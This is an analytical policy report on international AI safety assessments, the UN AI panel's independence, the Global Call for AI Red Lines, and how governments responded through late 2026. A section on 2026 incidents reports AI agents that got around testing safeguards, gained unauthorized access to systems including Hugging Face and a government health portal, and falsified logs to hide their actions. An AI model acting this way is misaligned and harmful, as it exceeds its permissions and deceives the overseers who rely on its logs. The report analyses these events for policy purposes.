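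Taking sides in party politics does more damage to trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later study of 4,260 Americans, the economist Floyd Zhang told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who read about it trusted *Nature* much less, trusted scientists in general less, and were less interested in *Nature*'s articles on COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust rose little if at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

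A call for red lines is more like the power plant post than an election endorsement, especially since its signatories come from many countries and parties. That could change if AI regulation became a partisan issue, as climate policy has in the United States.

Surveys suggest that most people are comfortable with scientists in politics. In the largest, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Cologna, Mede and colleagues questioned 71,922 people. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most respondents (83%) agreed that scientists should communicate with the public, but only 52% thought that scientists should be more involved in making policy.

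None of these studies tested how people judge somebody who leads an official assessment and campaigns on the same subject. The participants judged an invented scientist, a journal or scientists in general. They were also members of the public, and a government that wants to reject the UN panel's findings can cite a signature on a campaign page as a respectable-sounding reason even if its voters trust Bengio. Researchers could test the general reader's reaction by showing people the same finding from the Safety Report with and without a sentence saying that its chair has called for red lines.

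### What the critics have said

Critics have questioned the UN panel's independence since before it first met, though mostly for other reasons. The United States and Paraguay voted against its membership in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour. The US representative objected that the UN had exceeded its mandate, complained of the "nontransparent way" the members had been chosen, and said that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The newspaper also reported that António Guterres said the 40 members had been picked from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

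Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank. Its representative said that his role in running a large state-owned bank could be a conflict of interest, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At the same meeting, the British representative asked the panel to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

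More people worry about the influence of AI companies. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that the forum, a civil society group, had asked for strict rules on conflicts of interest. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when governments were designing the panel, adds that the governments never agreed on its working methods, so the members had to invent their own rules while writing a report.

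The most detailed criticism came a week after the July report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accept that the members are honest but argue that readers cannot check this. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests. It also relied heavily on evidence from companies, despite warning that they assess their own products.

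They also asked why the panel gave catastrophic risk so much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and noted that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. This is the closest any of these critics comes to raising the overlap with the Global Call, but neither they nor Oweke mentions the campaign. The charge can't be tested without knowing how the panel chose its topics, which Tucker and colleagues want it to publish. They disclose that they have their own connection to the panel, because Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

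The UN's FAQ partly addresses these concerns. It says that panel members must disclose their interests and that the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. But disclosure to the UN doesn't help readers who can't see the forms. The UK government has said there was "no industry or government influence" over the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which is a strong claim given that it commissioned the report and supplies part of the secretariat.

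It is hard to find examples of AI companies publicly attacking either assessment's independence. Several companies have staff on the panel or reviewed the Safety Report, so they have better ways to object.

### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish by 2035

Advocacy can affect an assessment when a campaigner chairs it, and also when campaign material is used as evidence. The latter happened in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change. A paragraph in the chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was wrong, because glaciers hundreds of metres thick can't melt that quickly.

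The IPCC had cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which was based on remarks by an Indian glaciologist and not on a published study. At each step somebody trusted the previous source, and the claim looked more respectable. WWF doesn't seem to have invented or exaggerated anything. It repeated a journalist's account of a scientist's remarks, and the IPCC then treated a campaign group's report as if it were research.

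The IPCC's review process should have caught the mistake. Reviewers had queried the passage in draft, but the date stayed in. When an Indian government paper questioned claims about rapid glacier loss in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the paragraph was poorly substantiated. It was one paragraph in a volume of more than 900 pages and was not in the summary for policymakers. A Dutch government agency later checked the regional chapters and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. But opponents of climate policy used the mistake for years, and Pachauri's scorn had made the damage much worse.

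The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's August 2010 report recommended stronger checks that authors respond to reviewers, clearer rules for sources that had not been peer reviewed, and a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Some of the IPCC's leaders had also made statements that sounded like support for particular climate policies, and the council thought that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility.

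That is the most direct expert judgement on Bengio's position, though it is about a different body. The reviewers were concerned with the leaders of an official assessment during a scandal, when opponents were looking for signs of bias. Such leaders have much more to lose than an ordinary scientist posting on Facebook, which may explain why the judgement seems to conflict with Kotcher and colleagues' finding that advocacy is mostly harmless.

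### Could it happen to an AI assessment?

Under the Safety Report's rules, writers should cite only high-quality sources, peer-reviewed or not, and acknowledge their limits. The team's citation of the Global Call is harmless because it is used only to show that campaigns for red lines exist. It would be more worrying if a future edition cited the organisers' account of how their workshops agreed on the same six dangers. That would turn a claim about the campaign's own events into a finding about what experts think, much as a remark to a magazine became a finding about glaciers.

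The Future Society's role as a reviewer is a smaller concern, because it was one of about thirty civil society reviewers and companies with the opposite interest reviewed the same draft. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so people could confirm that reviewers had questioned the glacier date. If the AI assessments did the same, anyone could look up what The Future Society or Meta had asked for and whether they got it.

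A mistake of this kind is more likely to come from company material than from campaigners' writing, because both assessments rely on company material far more and outsiders often can't repeat the companies' tests. The UN panel's hurried July report is also more vulnerable to such mistakes than the Safety Report, because fewer outsiders had checked it.

### What the rules cover

| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
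|---|---|---|---|
| Must contributors disclose interests? | Reports should be transparent about them | Yes, when nominated and while serving | Yes |
| Can the public see the declarations? | The 2026 list of contributors gives employers | None appeared with the July report | No |
| Who decides whether there is a conflict? | The 2024 rules don't specify | The founding resolution doesn't specify | A standing committee |
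| Are sources without peer review allowed? | Yes, if they are of high quality | The founding resolution doesn't specify | Yes, under special rules |

The Safety Report's rules date from February 2024, when the UK government said they should be reviewed before any further reports. The government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025, records a change to the list of advisers but none to the rules.

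Governments tightened the UN panel's disclosure rules during the negotiations. A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. In the final resolution, the UN General Assembly dropped those three adjectives and required disclosure of all conflicts, which could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a member's impartiality. A signature on a campaign is most naturally described as a *perceived* conflict, so the final rule may cover it less clearly than the draft did.

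Assessing the evidence while calling for a ban may not be a conflict of interest. The policy that the IPCC adopted after the glacier affair distinguishes conflicts from bias. Somebody who holds a strong opinion and gains nothing personally from it has a bias, which the IPCC manages by choosing authors with a balance of views. Bengio's signature reflects a bias in this sense. His post at LawZero, which works on safer kinds of AI, is a more ordinary professional interest, because strict rules on dangerous systems could increase demand for its research. Both assessments disclose that post.

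Other bodies go further. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. They want the UN panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee that can tell members to withdraw from a discussion.

The second proposal would help campaigners most. The Global Call's organisers have asked for a brief on verifiable red lines, and the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both signed the call. If the panel writes the brief, somebody else could lead the work, since the panel can have up to three vice-chairs and has 38 other members. Bengio and Ressa would lose some influence over the text, but a government that disliked the result would have to find fault with the brief itself.

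## What have governments done with the AI assessments so far?

Governments have discussed both AI assessments, but by late November 2026 no international meeting had produced a binding prohibition in response. They came closest to the Global Call's demand in September, when leaders and ministers from twenty countries, together with the European Commission, issued a statement asking for mandatory testing of advanced AI. The signatories cited recent incidents and warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but named neither assessment.

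### From Paris to New York

| Meeting | Main outcome | Does the text cite an assessment? | Does it prohibit anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Joint statement | No | No |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration | Not established | No |
| Geneva Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Discussion, plus initiatives from the UN Secretary-General | No negotiated text reported | No |
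| General Assembly, September 2026 | Statement by a group of leaders | No | No |
| General Assembly, November 2026 | Russian draft resolution | Not established | Apparently not |

The first full edition of the Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's statement. They praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and renewed their promise to set up a UN panel, but they didn't mention the report, which governments had requested at Bletchley. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government, which had commissioned the report and wasn't objecting to it, said the statement was unclear about global governance and didn't do enough on national security.

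A year later in New Delhi, the United States did sign the summit declaration, along with China and dozens of other countries. The declaration was easy to sign because it is voluntary and forbids nothing. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. India's technology minister had written a foreword to the second Safety Report, which appeared about two weeks before the summit.

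The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its July report for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel describes the report as "a common scientific starting point" for the talks, and all 193 UN member states received it beforehand, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people took part, with representatives from 170 countries. News coverage of the Dialogue mentions no negotiated text, so states probably had nothing to refuse.

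Most of the concrete proposals in Geneva came from António Guterres. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a pledge on child safety, a network to help countries build AI skills, a global fund for AI, and an initiative on environmental transparency. Guterres argued for the pledge by pointing out that medicines must be proved safe before they reach children. The scientists in Beijing wanted the same burden of proof for systems that might copy themselves or help build weapons, but Guterres applied it to harms that parents can already see. None of the four initiatives deals mainly with loss of control or biological weapons. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian diplomat and one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, called the risks "very real" and added that governments should not "stop the innovation".

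Governments disagreed more openly in New York that autumn. At a Security Council meeting in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that "some major powers" wanted to preserve their technological lead. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of everyone in AI and meant to stay there.

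Two months later the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, passed a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the sponsors want developing countries to have more access to AI and stress that a handful of companies and states must not monopolise it. They left military uses out of the draft. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

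Both Russian articles rely on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, who said that Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. Some of those states may simply have been unwilling to support a Russian text. The dispute he describes was about who should have AI, which a better estimate of the dangers wouldn't settle. According to Vedomosti, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in 2024.

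### Has the end-of-2026 deadline been met?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. As of 25 November 2026, no such agreement existed or was close. Governments don't negotiate enforcement in five weeks, so the demand as worded has almost certainly failed.

The organisers' easier goals for the same date were either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. There is no sign of such a resolution. The September statement looks more like the joint statement, so it is the best argument that governments have partly met the demand.

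Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September. The copy published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) lists 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. (News reports that count 21 countries may be counting Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed.) The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

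Under this plan, governments would meet when an AI system crossed a threshold, whereas a red line would forbid the system. The signatories don't say where the thresholds lie, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement creates no agency and binds nobody. The statement doesn't announce treaty talks either, so it falls short even of the organisers' easier goal.

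It may still be a useful step towards that goal. Any agreed prohibition would need standards and verification, and *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors help to enforce a treaty that forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The signatories' countries therefore have at most a tenth of that computing power between them.

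The UN vote that comes closest to setting an AI red line concerns nuclear weapons. By March 2026 the General Assembly had voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a Mexican resolution that warns against integrating AI into nuclear command systems and insists on human supervision, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, so the headline's claim that it "sets limits" is too strong. The organisers of the Global Call also say that the United States and China have already agreed on the principle of human control of nuclear launches. Governments reached these positions without help from the UN panel, which isn't allowed to study military AI.

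Some UN officials have gone further than the member states. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines. On 23 November, Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026). He asked for risk management rather than prohibition, and his timetable would move the date to late 2027. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

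### How would we know that a report changed a decision?

A citation is easy to find but may show only that an official wanted a reputable source to cite. Claims of influence are also easy to make. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, write that their centre proposed an international AI panel to a UN advisory body and that this "informed" the body's recommendations. That may well be true, but other people had been proposing an IPCC for AI for years, and the advisory body might have recommended a panel anyway.

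Four kinds of evidence would make a claim of influence more convincing:

- **Timing.** Officials made the decision after the report came out, and had not already settled on it.
- **Wording.** They used a phrase, number or proposal that is distinctive of the report and not common elsewhere.
- **Testimony.** People who took part say that the report changed what they did, preferably people with no reason to flatter its writers.
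- **Rivals.** No other event explains the decision as well.

California's SB 53 does well on this test because its author added ideas from the state's commissioned report to a bill already before the legislature. The leaders' statement of September 2026 is a harder and more important case, since no other government action comes closer to what the Global Call demands.

The UN panel's report could have influenced the statement, because it came out nearly twelve weeks earlier, which gave advisers time to read it and draft something. The panel's first brief can't have had much effect, because it appeared on the same day as the statement. Guterres welcomed both in one message, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, but that shows only that he approved of them.

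The statement's wording is weaker evidence. The leaders write that AI development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", which resembles the panel's central warning about safeguards. Their demand for independent evaluation would also address the panel's complaint that no outsider verifies the companies' thresholds. But company executives, safety institutes and campaigners had all used this language since at least the Seoul summit in 2024, and the statement contains no figure or phrase that could only have come from one of the assessments.

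Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted because of concerns expressed by people at AI companies, according to Anews, which suggests that the assessments did not prompt the statement. But this is a second-hand summary of one interview, and politicians don't always know or say what moved them. The drafters may also have had a tactical reason to leave out the UN panel, because the statement is open to new signatories and the United States would be less likely to join if the text praised a body it had voted against. No evidence shows that they considered this, though. As far as is known, the two assessments were at most part of the background to the statement.

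### The incidents of 2026

Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems without permission explain the statement better. The leaders describe AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

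The official responses after these incidents were also more concerned with dangerous AI systems than the responses after either report.

| What came first | What officials did next | What they wanted done |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Voluntary cooperation |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | Geneva Dialogue and Guterres's four initiatives | Protection of children, wider access to AI, environmental disclosure |
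| Incidents, from July 2026 | Leaders' statement, US–China incident channel | Testing before release, outside evaluation, reports of serious incidents |

The comparison is fairer to the Safety Report than to the UN panel. The Safety Report had been out for about five months before the attack on Hugging Face, with no comparable official response apparent in that time. OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July. The UN report was less than two weeks old when the attack began, so nobody can say how governments would have responded to it if the attack had not happened.

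When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a line of communication for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which give the dialogue different names. The White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

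US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the visit that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that in November he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". His remarks are fairly direct evidence that officials had uncontrolled agents in mind. But the incidents can't fully explain the talks, because American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI risk in 2024.

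The incidents and the expert reports aren't entirely separate causes either, because somebody had to explain what the Hugging Face attack meant. The UN press release for the panel's brief describes two interpretations. One is that companies had neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers graver, is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. A government that believed only the first would ask for better security. The leaders who signed the September statement asked for AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control" and for an institution to watch for capability thresholds, so they seem to have taken the second seriously.

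Researchers had warned about such behaviour for years, and both assessments had summarised their experiments. Politicians might have been slower to see the attack as a control problem if they had never heard of those experiments. The assessments could plausibly have influenced politicians in this way, but that is hard to test because leaders also heard the same idea from company executives and the press.

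Governments did not adopt a prohibition even after the incidents. Agents acting on their own had done the kind of thing that the scientists in Beijing wanted to forbid in 2024, but governments responded to a real attack with proposals for testing, reporting and better communication. This is discouraging for campaigners who expect a more alarming report to bring about a ban.

### Is information what governments lack?

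PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its campaigners but could not act without public support. If most politicians are in that position, another assessment would repeat what they already believe, and campaigners would do better to organise voters.

One conversation, reported by the group seeking support, is weak evidence. Officials may also tell campaigners that they agree but cannot act just to end a meeting politely. The American position supports the objection much more strongly. When the US voted against the UN panel's membership in February, its representative said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", as AP (2026) reported. She objected to international bodies holding that authority, and no finding about biological weapons or deceptive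 models would resolve that objection. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations with China allow, according to VOA.

Defenders of the assessments reply that governments will need shared facts when they eventually negotiate. At the launch of the UN panel's report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the report gave decision makers a shared scientific language, according to UN News. Guterres had said when the Assembly appointed the panel that the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

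The reply is convincing for countries that can't test advanced models themselves. The September signatories, who include the presidents of Kenya and Moldova, asked for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They wouldn't have asked if they thought they had enough information. The reply is less convincing for the United States and China, which have their own experts and most of the leading AI companies. So the governments with the least information are also the least able to stop a dangerous system, and at least one of the two most able to do so lacks the political will.

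Voters can push a government into talks without knowing how to define loss of control, but negotiators then need shared facts, and a definition. The US–China channel has already reached that stage. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Negotiators could adapt the definition of loss of control from the UN panel's brief without endorsing the panel. The White House has not said which kinds of incident the channel will cover.
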